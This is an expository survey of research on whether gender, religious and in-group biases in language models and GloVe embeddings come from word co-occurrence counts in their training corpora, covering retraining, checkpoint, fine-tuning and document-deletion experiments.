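Dolma presumably contains many phrases like "female engineer", which would bring women's share in male occupations closer to half, but OLMo's prompts contain none. The counts also include pronouns for people other than the worker, as in "The doctor examined her". When OLMo continues "On a typical day, the doctor", the first pronoun will usually refer to the doctor. This difference may be one reason women's share fell by 12.6 points among healthcare practitioners, one of the largest drops in any sector.

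Sampling may also have increased the skew, because one of the four settings used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words even more likely. If the model gives "she" a probability of 20 percent and "he" 80 percent, this setting lowers "she" to 12 percent. But Thaler and colleagues found little difference between the settings, so sampling probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

The mismatch explanation doesn't fit all the OLMo results. If writers mention gender mainly when it is unexpected, male occupations should look more male in the output than in the corpus, and female ones more female. But personal care, which leans female in Dolma, was 5.6 points less female in the base model's texts, and women's share rose only in cleaning and maintenance. This looks more like a general shift towards men than an exaggeration of each occupation's lean, although sector averages may hide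 exceptions.

These results are good evidence that the base model reproduces the corpus's male lean and much of its ordering of occupations, but they don't establish that the model makes the lean stronger. Thaler and colleagues didn't test this directly, either by counting only the Dolma sentences that resemble the prompts or by having the base model continue openings taken from Dolma.

### A newer OLMo model leans the other way

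The results were different for OLMo 3, a later model in the same series. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter version write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not specify gender. A second language model then labelled each main character's gender. Its labels were correct for 90.5 percent of stories whose prompts had specified the gender. Counting pronouns would have missed many characters, because 15.9 percent of those stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

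The older base model wrote about too few women, but this one wrote about too many by the standard of American labour statistics. An initial check found too many women in nearly all of 84 candidate occupations. The ordering of occupations was still stereotypical. Across all versions of the model, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

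Gadhia and colleagues compared the base model with labour statistics, not with counts from its pretraining corpus, so it isn't clear whether the female lean comes from the text. A newer corpus may mention more women, or a prompt for a life story may resemble a part of the corpus where women are common. The second would be another mismatch of the kind Seshadri and colleagues describe.

They did count the 2.1 million examples used for the first stage of tuning. Female words were 7.7 percent more common than male ones, but most mentions of the 15 occupations were of men. After training on this text, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high as in the base model. An auditor who had counted pronouns near occupations in the tuning data would have expected a shift towards men, and the overall surplus of female words seems much too small to explain the change. As in the older study,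 the base model received different prompts from the tuned ones, so the factor of 2.31 may partly reflect the wording of the prompts.

### Training the same model on different text

Researchers can learn more by training the same kind of model on different corpora. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, in four sizes from 11 to 110 million parameters. They trained each size on English Wikipedia, CC-100 (a filtered collection of Common Crawl pages), or both.

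In one test, models filled the gap in sentences such as "Muslim people are ___" for about 50 groups, and a separate program rated how negative their most likely words were. Models trained on CC-100 produced the most negative words, including "stupid" and "insane". Models trained on Wikipedia produced the least negative ones, and models trained on both fell in between. The corpora showed the same pattern, with sentences about nearly all the groups more negative in CC-100 than in Wikipedia. The match is somewhat less convincing than it looks, because the same program rated both the corpora and the models' words. If it treats the mere mention of some groups as negative, that error would appear in both sets of ratings.

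The results for gender were less clear. Ali and colleagues compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences about 28 occupations, after adjusting for how likely each pronoun was without the occupation. As the models grew, the gap between the pronouns widened slightly for those trained on Wikipedia and seemed to narrow for those trained on CC-100. To explain this, they compared how often each occupation occurred with male and female pronouns in the two corpora. "Professor" and "teacher" occurred with male pronouns significantly more often in Wikipedia than in CC-100. But "nurse" occurred with female pronouns significantly more often in CC-100, so that stereotype was stronger there. Of the 20 comparisons listed for the ten occupations with the largest differences, 15 were not significant.

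When Ali and colleagues trained the models further to detect toxic comments, the choice of pretraining corpus mattered much less. Larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences regardless of corpus, and all the models made the most errors on sentences with words such as "gay" and "homosexual". Ali and colleagues think these errors come from the examples used for the further training, where such words probably appear disproportionately in toxic sentences. Counts from a pretraining corpus would not reveal such a problem.

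This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation within a single model, because the researchers chose the training text and kept the model's design the same. However, Wikipedia and CC-100 differ in topics, style and quality as well as in word counts, and any of these could have caused the differences in the results. Training also lasted only 8,000 steps, so fully trained models might behave differently.

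In medicine, the effect of a corpus on bias seems hard to predict. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) introduces a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens and compares models trained on it with models trained on two general web corpora, SlimPajama and FineWeb. It tests whether a patient's demographic group affects the models' tendency to prescribe opioids. Models trained on the healthcare corpus prescribed too much for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients, among others, and too little for elderly patients. Models trained on web text had different biases. The pattern also varied with architecture, so two models can learn different biases from the same word counts.

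### Bias in sentences without gendered associations

If models learned gender bias only from words that occur more often with one pronoun, the bias should disappear from sentences that contain no such words. Belem and colleagues tested this on 28 models, using their PMI scores for the Pile. They began with 500 words with scores close to zero and asked ChatGPT to write short sentences with them. Each sentence had a "he" version and a "she" version. They also used items from WinoBias and from Winogender, a similar test by Rudinger and colleagues. They then removed every sentence containing a word whose score was beyond a set limit in either direction.

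A model passed the test on a pair of sentences if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The models passed on only 9 to 41 percent of the pairs. Given "We appreciate that he's here" and the same sentence with "she", 22 of the 28 models preferred "he". Making the filter stricter made little difference on the shortest sentences, where the pass rate rose by at most 1.33 percentage points compared with the unfiltered set. It rose by up to 6.2 points on WinoBias and 11.8 on Winogender, but for some models it fell.

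Belem and colleagues conclude that the bias does not come solely from gender-related words and may not be a simple effect of the pretraining data. A simpler explanation for part of it is that the filter removes bias relative to the corpus-wide rate of each pronoun, while the test measures bias relative to equal shares. Their score is relative to that corpus-wide rate, so in the invented corpus with 30 percent female pronouns, a word with a score of zero occurs near "he" 2.33 times as often as near "she". A model that learned these counts perfectly would fail the test, whose limit is 1.65. The test also scores the whole sentence, including the pronoun, so the pronoun's own frequency affects the result.

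This could explain why all the larger models favoured "he" on the filtered WinoBias and Winogender sentences, by margins of more than 40 percentage points, but not why several models favoured "she" on ChatGPT's sentences. On the shortest of these, OLMo 7B preferred the female version more often than the male one by 48 points, while Mixtral preferred the male version by 52. Results also differed between models trained on some of the same text. Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile, favoured "she" by 21 points, and OPT 6.7B, trained partly on the Pile, favoured "he" by 51.

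Some of this variation may be chance. Belem and colleagues compared Pythia models trained on the Pile with versions trained on a copy without duplicates. On the shortest sentences, the pass rate for the versions trained without duplicates was up to 7 points higher at some model sizes and up to 17 points lower at others, with no consistent pattern. Nguyen's experiment with shuffled training text also showed that models can differ when their counts are identical. The variation may also arise because a filter on single words ignores phrases and sentence structure, which can carry their own associations. Whatever the cause, single-word counts are a poor guide to a model's preference in sentences without a strong cue.

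### Speech translation and the frequency of each word

In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian follow the training frequencies of individual words when choosing between masculine and feminine forms. The words "I have become a student" don't reveal the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation must use either *diventato* (masculine) or *diventata* (feminine) for "become". The models had learned from a single public dataset, so the researchers could count both forms of each word in it.

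On average, the masculine form made up about 70 percent of a word's occurrences. Between 85 and 92 percent of the main model's feminine choices, depending on the language, were the rarer form of the word in the training data. If the model had always chosen the more common form, it would have produced few feminine forms, and only for words that are usually feminine. Most of its masculine choices were the more common form, as expected when masculine forms dominate.

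Conti and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general preference for the masculine rather than the frequencies of individual words. To isolate that preference, they replaced the speech input with zeros, so the model had to choose using only the preceding translated words. It then gave the masculine form an average probability of 74 to 81 percent, more than the form's share of the training data. For example, the masculine *diventato* had a 57 percent share of the training data but a probability of 85 percent without speech. With the speech input restored, the model gave the feminine *diventata* a probability of 99 percent.

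The model evidently used the speaker's voice, and a voice that is probably a woman's is a good reason to choose a feminine form regardless of the word's usual frequency. Its feminine choices therefore aren't strong evidence against a link between counts and associations. It chose correctly for 77 to 81 percent of feminine words and 91 to 94 percent of masculine ones, so the masculine preference still caused more errors for women. A second type of model used the voice less effectively, and its choices were closer to those it made without speech.

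The figures without speech are a better test of what the model learned from text, and they agree with the counts in direction but not in size. The comparison may also be mismatched, because the counts cover every occurrence of a word in the training data, while the test covers only words that refer to the speaker. The lesson for an audit is that a skew in word counts affects a model most when the input gives it no better evidence about the person, as with the prompt "The nurse said that". The skew matters less for a résumé with a name at the top, because the name is better evidence.

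### What a correlation cannot show

A strong correlation between Dolma's counts and the base model's output does not prove that the counted sentences caused the output, because society influences both those sentences and the rest of the text. Because most nurses are women, "nurse" often occurs near "she", but also near women's names and in articles about women's careers. A model could learn the association from any of these. A base model's only source of information about society is its training text, so the association must come from somewhere in the corpus, but not necessarily from the sentences an auditor counted.

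Almost any reasonable measure of occupations and gender would also correlate with the model's output. Since Valentini and colleagues' Wikipedia scores tracked American employment figures, labour statistics would probably predict much of OLMo's output too. A more informative test would be whether Dolma's counts predict the output better than labour statistics or another corpus's counts do, especially for occupations where these disagree. Thaler and colleagues compared the model with both Dolma and labour statistics, but they did not test which of the two predicted its output better.

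Bias in a tuned model is harder to trace to its source, because people write and rate many of the tuning examples, and they live in the same society as the people who wrote the web pages. If a tuned model still links construction with men, the association may have survived from pretraining, or the model may have learned it again from the tuning data. A correlation with the pretraining corpus would look the same in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to change the counts, keep the rest of the text as similar as possible and train the model again.

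## How inherited bias changes during training and later tuning

Retraining a model on text with changed word counts is informative only if researchers know how much its bias varies when the counts stay the same. They can measure this variation by testing copies of the model, called checkpoints, saved at intervals during training. Other experiments measure how much of the bias remains after developers train the model further for a particular use.

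### Gender in a small model, pass by pass

In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM, a kind of neural network common before transformers, on about 90 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They did three training runs with different random seeds, each making 40 passes through the text. At each checkpoint they trained a simple classifier to tell the embeddings of words like "daughter" from those of words like "son".

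Its accuracy reached about 85 percent after one pass through the training data and 93 percent after three. Meanwhile, most of the gender information became concentrated in a single coordinate of the embeddings. The researchers divide this process into three phases. During formation, roughly the first 30 percent of the first pass, the coordinate that best separated the genders kept changing. During consolidation, the model settled on one coordinate and rearranged its embeddings around it. During specialisation, from about the third pass, it strengthened the signal in that coordinate. The coordinate mainly distinguished female words from all others, while information about male words was spread across the other coordinates.

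Van der Wal and colleagues also scored 54 occupations by their position along the gender direction and compared the scores with counts from the training text. In the formation phase, a word's frequency best predicted a high score. That link faded during consolidation, and the scores came to correlate at about 0.4 with the shares of men and women in American labour statistics. The correlation rose fastest as the scores began to follow the difference between a word's PMI with male words and its PMI with female words.

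Common words may pick up a gender association earlier in training than rare ones. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the text, became associated with women before "receptionist", which occurs 66 times. But word frequency could also have distorted the early scores, since embedding-based measures show gender bias even in shuffled text.

The model was not trained on labour statistics, and the PMI difference in the Wikipedia text correlated with them at only 0.33. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the model learned about gender from information that PMI doesn't capture. That is plausible, but with 54 occupations, the gap between 0.33 and 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

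They also tested whether the embeddings affected the model's behaviour, by repeatedly subtracting the gender direction from them. To measure bias, they compared the model's internal representation of a sentence about, say, a janitor playing the guitar with its representations of the same sentence about a man and about a woman. Three rounds of subtraction reduced the measured bias and barely harmed the model's predictions. The method worked much better at the end of training than after the first training pass, presumably because the gender information was more concentrated by then. A single round made the embeddings of female-leaning occupations less female but those of male-leaning ones slightly more male.

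*Taking a Step Back*, a doctoral thesis (van der Wal, 2026), repeats some of these tests on two transformers, BERT and the 70-million-parameter Pythia. Neither had a single dominant gender coordinate, and a classifier needed up to 10 percent of the coordinates to identify gender well. The correlation between the embedding scores and the behavioural test rose from 0.27 early in training to 0.57 at the end in Pythia, but fell from 0.55 to 0.34 in BERT. The three phases may therefore be specific to the LSTM. The thesis doesn't test whether word counts predict bias in the transformers.

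Any large model has probably passed the early phases of learning about gender, because words for men and women are so common. Associations with a small religious or ethnic group rest on far fewer examples and may still be changing when training ends.

### Why one final score can mislead

Gender bias keeps changing late in training. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) measured bias in checkpoints that other researchers had saved while retraining BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. They had each checkpoint fill the gap in sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions, then divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she" to get a bias score.

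RoBERTa's average prediction error levelled off after about 50,000 of its one million training steps. To be safe, Tang and Jiang measured fluctuations only from step 500,000 onwards. For every profession, the standard deviation of the score across these checkpoints was still at least 21 percent of its mean, and for one it was 95 percent.

The measure exaggerates some of these changes. If the probability of "she" falls from 2 percent to 1 percent and the probability of "he" rises from 98 percent to 99 percent, the ratio rises from 49 to 99, although almost every completion contains "he" in both cases. The test also used only one short sentence per profession, so a change in how the model handles that sentence looks like a change in its association between the profession and gender.

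Scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 from run to run across five BERT runs with different seeds, even after Tang and Jiang averaged each run's late checkpoints. If the disagreement is random, nothing in the corpus could correlate with a single run's scores at more than about 0.77, the square root of 0.60. Word counts that correlate at 0.6 with one model's scores may therefore be better predictors than they appear.

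Tang and Jiang also tested whether word frequency explains the fluctuations, for example because a model has more evidence about common professions. The correlation was below 0.20 in either direction. This is weak evidence about whether counts cause bias, because the test concerned how steady a score is, not its size or direction. The frequencies also came from Google's collection of books published between 1700 and 2000, a poor substitute for the models' own training text.

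If someone balances the pronouns near "nurse", trains one new model and finds that its bias score has halved, the edit may not be the cause, because two models trained on the original text with different seeds might differ by as much. A convincing retraining experiment needs several runs with the original counts and several with the edited ones, and it should average scores over late checkpoints and varied sentences.

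### What survived fine-tuning in older models

Around 2020, developers usually fine-tuned a model like BERT for one task, such as sorting biographies by occupation. They added a small output layer and trained the model on labelled examples. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they named the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that bias from pretraining carries over into harmful behaviour on the later task.

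They fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. The first used more than 400,000 online biographies from 28 occupations, and they measured bias by comparing how often the model recognised women's and men's occupations. The second used nearly 130,000 comments by Wikipedia editors, and they measured how often the model flagged harmless comments as toxic when the comments mentioned a group such as gay or Jewish people. Before fine-tuning, they removed gender associations from the model's representations, added random noise to its embeddings, or skipped pretraining and started from random values.

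These changes made little difference on the biographies. At every level of debiasing, the model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon who was male as one who was female. The gaps across occupations in models without pretraining correlated at 0.93 with those in the pretrained model. On the toxicity task, the correlation was 0.64. Skipping pretraining on this task modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay".

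Bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias after it, at 0.43 for biographies and 0.59 for comments. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to the fine-tuning data, which reflects the same society as the pretraining corpus. In their regression for the biographies, a 10 percent increase in the share of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 percent rise in women's recognition rate relative to men's. A reduction in the model's original pronoun bias as large as the one debiasing achieved for "nurse" was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent in that relative rate.

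Editing word counts in the fine-tuning data did little to reduce bias in the pretrained models. Balancing the number of men and women in each occupation left the gaps almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.94 between the results before and after. For the toxicity task, deleting every mention of the identity terms left the pattern of false alarms largely intact in the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.93, but removed it in a model without pretraining, where the correlation was 0.09. Steed and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model already treated words such as "gay" as insults because web pages often use them that way.

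These results are consistent with each other if either source of bias is enough on its own. In that case, debiasing the pretrained model fails because the model relearns the association from the biographies, and deleting words from the comments fails because the model already learned the association in pretraining. An experiment that changes only one source can then find no effect even if that source matters.

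In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) propose that pretraining links a word like "gay" to the words that often surround it, which can then stand in for it when it is hidden during fine-tuning. They used PMI to find these proxies in the fine-tuning data and hid them along with the identity terms. For "gay" and "homosexual", this cut BERT's false alarms by more than 60 percent, while hiding only the identity terms did not reduce them.

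On biographies, the typical gap between men and women fell from 0.145 to 0.103 when Panda and colleagues hid only the identity terms, and to 0.088 when they also hid the proxies. Hiding 30 percent of all words at random reduced it to 0.110, so about three fifths of the larger improvement required no information about which words went together. Using counts to choose the words reduced the gap further, but lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

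*How Far Can It Go?* by Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) compares three ways of debiasing a model before fine-tuning it. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of training sentences with the gender terms swapped. Context-debias retrains the model to separate stereotyped words from gendered ones, and Sent-debias subtracts a gender direction from the finished representation of a sentence. The table gives the results for BERT-large on biographies. The last column shows a classifier's accuracy at predicting the stereotyped gender of words such as "nurse" from the model's embeddings. An accuracy of 0.50 is no better than chance.

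| Model before fine-tuning | Gap between men and women, original biographies | Gap, biographies with gender-swapped copies added | Accuracy in recovering stereotyped gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.135 | 0.122 | 0.78 |
| CDA | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.75 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.62 |
| Sent-debias | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.76 |

None of the methods noticeably narrowed the gap on the original biographies. Using gender-swapped text both before and during fine-tuning gave the smallest gap, as one would expect if both sources matter, but the margins of error are 0.02 to 0.03, so the differences in the table are at most suggestive. The result was clearer on a second measure, which was how far the model's prediction moved when the researchers swapped the gender words in a test biography. Sent-debias reduced the average shift from 0.051 to 0.007.

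The intrinsic tests would have been a misleading guide to the later results. A version of WEAT showed a large improvement for Context-debias and none for Sent-debias, while a pronoun test showed the reverse. Steed and colleagues had also used a pronoun test to check Sent-debias, a combination that Tokpo and colleagues consider unsuitable. That criticism doesn't affect the stronger evidence in the earlier study, which comes from models without pretraining.

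### From fine-tuned classifiers to prompted assistants

These experiments used predecessors of today's assistants and don't describe today's assistants well. RoBERTa and BERT are hundreds of times smaller than many later models, and fine-tuning turned them into single-task classifiers. People usually adapt an assistant by writing a prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged and provides no new labelled data to replace what it learned.

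In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on WinoBias. For each of its 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model picked that occupation as the pronoun's referent when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They did this first by comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers and then by asking a multiple-choice question. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more for every model.

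This high correlation is less surprising given that both measurements used the same parameters and sentences. It also doesn't show how much the size of the bias changed. When the prompt to Llama 3 8B included a few worked examples, the model's average bias fell from 27.7 to 5.6 percentage points on sentences whose grammar made the answer clear, but stayed at 46 percentage points on ambiguous sentences. The prompt helped the model find the right answer when there was one, but the model still favored stereotypical answers when there wasn't.

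Sivakumar and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For Mistral and Falcon, the biases of the two versions correlated at more than 0.98, although tuning made them somewhat smaller. In OLMo, tuning greatly changed how often women appeared in generated texts. These findings are compatible because developers may teach a model to write about more women without changing how it resolves an ambiguous pronoun.

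### "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) examined a bias that concerns no particular group, the tendency to favour one's own group over others. They had 56 models each write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and used a separate program to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

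In base models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 percent higher after "They are". Sentences from four pretraining corpora showed the same pattern, with figures of 68 and 69 percent. The difference is weak evidence that training amplifies the bias, because not all the models were trained on those four corpora. Most of the models were also statistically indistinguishable from the human average when tested individually. Some of the favouritism may come from marketing text, since companies often describe themselves on the web in sentences that begin with "We are".

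Instruction-tuned models showed less bias, but most of them received a different prompt. Where Hu and colleagues could compare tuned and untuned models of the same size, the tuned models' text was less hostile after "They are" but not significantly less favourable after "We are".

The researchers then changed the training text directly. Retraining models on a large corpus was too expensive, so they further trained existing ones on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. For these models, the figures corresponding to the earlier 93 and 115 percent were 86 and 82 percent before the extra training and 361 and 550 percent after it. The researchers also removed favourable "We are" posts and hostile "They are" posts before training the smallest GPT-2 model. Removing half of these posts reduced the bias only slightly. Removing all of them brought it back to about the original model's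 level or below.

This shows that selecting text can control a bias a model acquires in later training. The experiment is less informative about pretraining, where a model starts with no associations and the relevant sentences are a tiny part of the corpus. The researchers also chose posts by sentiment, the same property the test measured, so the result doesn't show whether related forms of hostility declined too.

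### Stereotypes shared by recent assistants

Recent models score very well on older multiple-choice tests of bias, but stereotypes still appear in what they write. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 short stories in 10 languages from 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the model to fill in the others. Three language models then extracted the character's attributes from each story.

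An association between a fixed attribute *a* and an invented attribute *b* counted if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2:

$$\text{Lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

The logarithm of the lift is the PMI of the two attributes, so the method applies to a model's output the same kind of count that auditors make in a corpus. The method found 1,580 different associations. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated them, and an association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

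Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, and larger or more capable models did no better. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. All 23 models linked non-binary characters to the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters to finance. Le Jeune and colleagues think the overlap probably comes from shared pretraining data and similar tuning methods.

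That guess is reasonable, but the overlap alone can't establish it. Developers who collected entirely different web pages would still find many of the same stereotypes in them, and some models may have learned from text that other models wrote. Three quarters of the harmful associations appeared in fewer than half of the models, so differences in data and tuning could still have a large effect.

Models don't seem to have learned their stereotypes mainly from English and translated them, because their harmful associations differed too much between languages. In a typical model, about half of these associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. A link between rural characters and illiteracy, for instance, occurred almost only in languages associated with developing countries. Chance probably exaggerates the differences, because each model wrote only 36 stories from each attribute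 in each language. But chance wouldn't easily explain why the French, Italian and Dutch lists of associations resembled one another. An audit that counts only English text could therefore miss much of what a multilingual model has learned.

### Associations that don't describe the person

Co-occurrence counts can link a word to the wrong person, but recent evidence suggests that models make a similar mistake. *Guilt by Association* by Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tests for semantic leakage, in which an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the answer. When models were told that Henry likes koalas and then asked for Michael's favourite food, their answers tended to be closer in meaning to "koalas" than when the sentence about Henry was left out. In four of the nine models, this effect was stronger when the two names differed than when they matched.

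For gender, the researchers used 124 stereotyped concepts. In one prompt, for example, someone shopped at a cosmetics store, and in another someone only walked past it. The model then had to give the person's likely gender. Female-associated concepts that were only part of the scene raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2 to 34.8 percent. Across all the concepts, those that were only part of the scene had 73 percent as much effect as those the person engaged with.

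Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the next-word probabilities of four base models. When a person merely passed a stereotyped place or object, the odds of the matching pronoun were multiplied by about 1.9 on average, compared with 2.2 when the person engaged with it. The stereotypes ran in the same direction as in word embeddings for all 124 concepts. This agreement only weakly confirms a link to corpus counts, because most of the concepts came from lists that Caliskan and colleagues had already tested on embeddings. Still, the effect of merely passing something means that a crude count of words in the same passage may predict some behaviour better than a count restricted to words that describe the person.

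The base models' associations must come from pretraining, even if the developer keeps the corpus secret. Outsiders can't check the origin of associations this way in a model that is available only as a finished assistant, such as Gemini. Le Jeune and colleagues compared the number of harmful associations in each language with the amount of training text in that language and found no clear relationship. A more informative test would check whether each association is stronger in open web text in the languages where the models produce it.

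## Deleting documents and changing counts for word embeddings

Researchers first tested the effect of changing the counts on word embeddings, which one machine can train in about a day.

### A model that learns only from counts

The simplest model to test is GloVe, an embedding method that Pennington, Socher and Manning introduced in *GloVe* (2014). One program reads the corpus once and fills in a co-occurrence matrix, a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. A second program learns the vectors from that table and can run independently of the first, according to the Stanford NLP Group, which maintains the software. Because the second program uses only the table, changing the table changes all the data the model learns from. Word2vec, by contrast, works through the text one window at a time.

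The entries aren't plain counts. Two words that are d positions apart add 1/d to their entry, usually up to a distance of ten words. In "The nurse smiled because she had finished her shift", "she" adds one third to the entry for "nurse" and "she". Training then minimises

$$J=\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i\cdot u_j+b_i+c_j-\log X_{ij}\right)^2,\qquad f(x)=\min\left((x/100)^{0.75},\,1\right)$$

where X_ij is the entry for word i and a nearby word j, w_i is the vector of word i, u_j is the context vector of word j, and b_i and c_j are constants that absorb how common each word is. The function f gives an entry of 10 about 18 percent of the weight of an entry of 100 or more.

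GloVe gives no weight to zero entries, which make up 75 to 95 percent of its table of co-occurrence counts. Setting the entry for "engineer" and "she" to zero therefore removes it from training, rather than training GloVe to represent the words as rarely occurring together. The other entries then determine how the two words relate.

Tables from different texts can be added. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) did this in *A New Pair of GloVes* when they trained new vectors on 220 billion tokens from Dolma, counting each part of the corpus separately and merging the results. A document's counts can also be subtracted, so we know exactly how deleting it changes the table.

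### Predicting what a deletion will do

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan et al., 2019) used this property to estimate how much each document contributes to a WEAT score. Measuring the contributions directly would require deleting each document in turn and retraining, which is impossible with more than a million documents. The effect of a single document would also be smaller than the random variation between training runs.

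They used an influence function instead, a formula from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if its data changed slightly. After the subtraction of a document's counts, a word's old vector no longer gives the lowest penalty. The slope of the penalty at that point shows which way the vector should move, and the curvature shows how far:

$$\tilde w_i \approx w_i-\frac{1}{V}H_i^{-1}\left[\nabla L(\tilde X_i)-\nabla L(X_i)\right]$$

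Here V is the number of words in the vocabulary, X_i is word i's row before the deletion, X̃_i is the same row after it, ∇L is the slope, and H_i is the curvature.

Applying the formula to all of GloVe's parameters at once would require a curvature matrix with about 86 million rows for the larger of the two corpora. Brunet and colleagues avoided this by treating the context vectors and constants as fixed. Each word's vector then depends only on its own row of the table, and the matrix splits into 200-by-200 blocks. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) describes the same simplification as a weighted regression, in which a word's vector is the best fit to its row of log counts. WEAT uses only a few dozen words, so the program needs to update only the vectors of those that occur in the deleted document before recomputing the score.

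The experiments used two corpora and two WEAT tests. The first test compares science and arts words by their closeness to male and female words. A positive score means science words are closer to male words. The second test, which is socially harmless, compares musical instruments and weapons by their closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words.

| | Simple English Wikipedia | New York Times, 1987–2007 |
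|---|---|---|
| Articles | 29,344 | 1,412,846 |
| Tokens | 17 million | 976 million |
| Dimensions per vector | 75 | 200 |
| Science and arts score | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Instruments and weapons score | 0.11 | 1.32 |
| Articles removed at a time | 10 to 1,000 | 100 to 10,000 |

For each corpus and test, Brunet and colleagues trained ten embeddings with different random seeds and averaged the ten predictions for every article. They then removed sets of five different sizes, made up of either the articles predicted to raise the score most or the articles predicted to lower it most. After each removal, they trained five new embeddings from scratch. As a control, they removed 36 sets of randomly chosen articles.

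### What retraining showed

The predictions were very accurate, with an r² between predicted and measured scores of 0.986 to 0.997 across the sets for each corpus and test. A high r² was somewhat easier to reach because the sets ranged from ones that should raise the score a lot to ones that should lower it a lot. In the science and arts test on the *Times*, the formula also underestimated the change when a deletion reversed the score, though it put the sets in the right order.

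Removing the chosen articles changed the score significantly for 38 of 40 sets, and the two exceptions contained only ten articles each. Only two of the 36 random sets had a significant effect, no more than chance would produce. The random sets for the *Times* contained 10,000 articles each, so the loss of text alone can't explain the results.

Removing the 1,000 *Times* articles predicted to contribute most to the science and arts score, about 0.07 percent of the corpus, reversed the score, so that science words were now closer to the female words. The embeddings did as well as before on a standard test of analogies.

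Brunet and colleagues also tested whether simple counts could find the same articles. They computed WEAT from positive PMI values (PMI with negative values set to zero) and chose the articles whose removal changed that score most. The table shows the change in GloVe's science and arts score on Simple English Wikipedia. A fall of more than 100 percent means the score changed sign.

| Articles removed | Chosen with PMI | Chosen with the influence function |
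|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

This is fairly encouraging for audits, because someone who knows only the counts can delete 1 percent of the articles and cut the score by two thirds. But knowing how the model uses the counts makes the search for articles to delete much more efficient, especially when only a few can be deleted.

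Brunet and colleagues chose the articles for their effect on GloVe, but deleting them also affected word2vec. Removing 10,000 *Times* articles lowered word2vec's score from 1.35 to 0.11. This was a weaker response than GloVe's, since GloVe's score had already reversed after a tenth as many deletions.

### Control over bias, or a fragile test

These results may show that deleting a few articles can remove a bias, or only that it can change a test score. The headlines of the most influential articles support both readings. An obituary of a male astronomer and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men, were among the articles that raised the score. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about unequal pay and recognition, was among those that lowered it most, because it put women near scientific words even though its subject was discrimination. Four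 articles on oestrogen and hormone therapy also lowered the score, and two of them were among the three that lowered it most, although the women in them were presumably patients.

Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their respective WEAT lists, which have only eight words each. Across the test words, the logarithm of a word's frequency predicted how far the deletions moved its vector (r² = 0.828), and rare words moved most. A rare word has small entries in the table, so a few articles can change its vector considerably, yet it counts as much in the WEAT average as a common word like "he". Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test easy to manipulate.

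Leaving out rare words isn't a complete solution. Vallebueno and colleagues measured how closely Asian surnames were associated with words for outsiders in a century of American English. Using only the most common surnames exaggerated the association, probably because many belonged to historical figures such as Mao. The researchers recommend keeping the rare names and publishing an uncertainty interval that reflects how little data there is for them.

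McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, changed the counts without deleting any articles. The method reduced the counts from each article in proportion to its estimated contribution to the bias, and increased them for articles that lowered the bias. Instead of retraining, McGovern used the influence formula to update the vectors of the test words. The science and arts score fell from 0.577 to 0.461 and the instruments and weapons score from 1.04 to 0.964. These changes are modest and apply only to the test used to choose the weights. The starting scores are another reason for caution, because Brunet and colleagues had measured 0.957 and 0.108 using vectors with the same number of dimensions and a Wikipedia corpus with exactly as many articles and tokens. McGovern doesn't explain the difference, which is far larger than the effect of the method.

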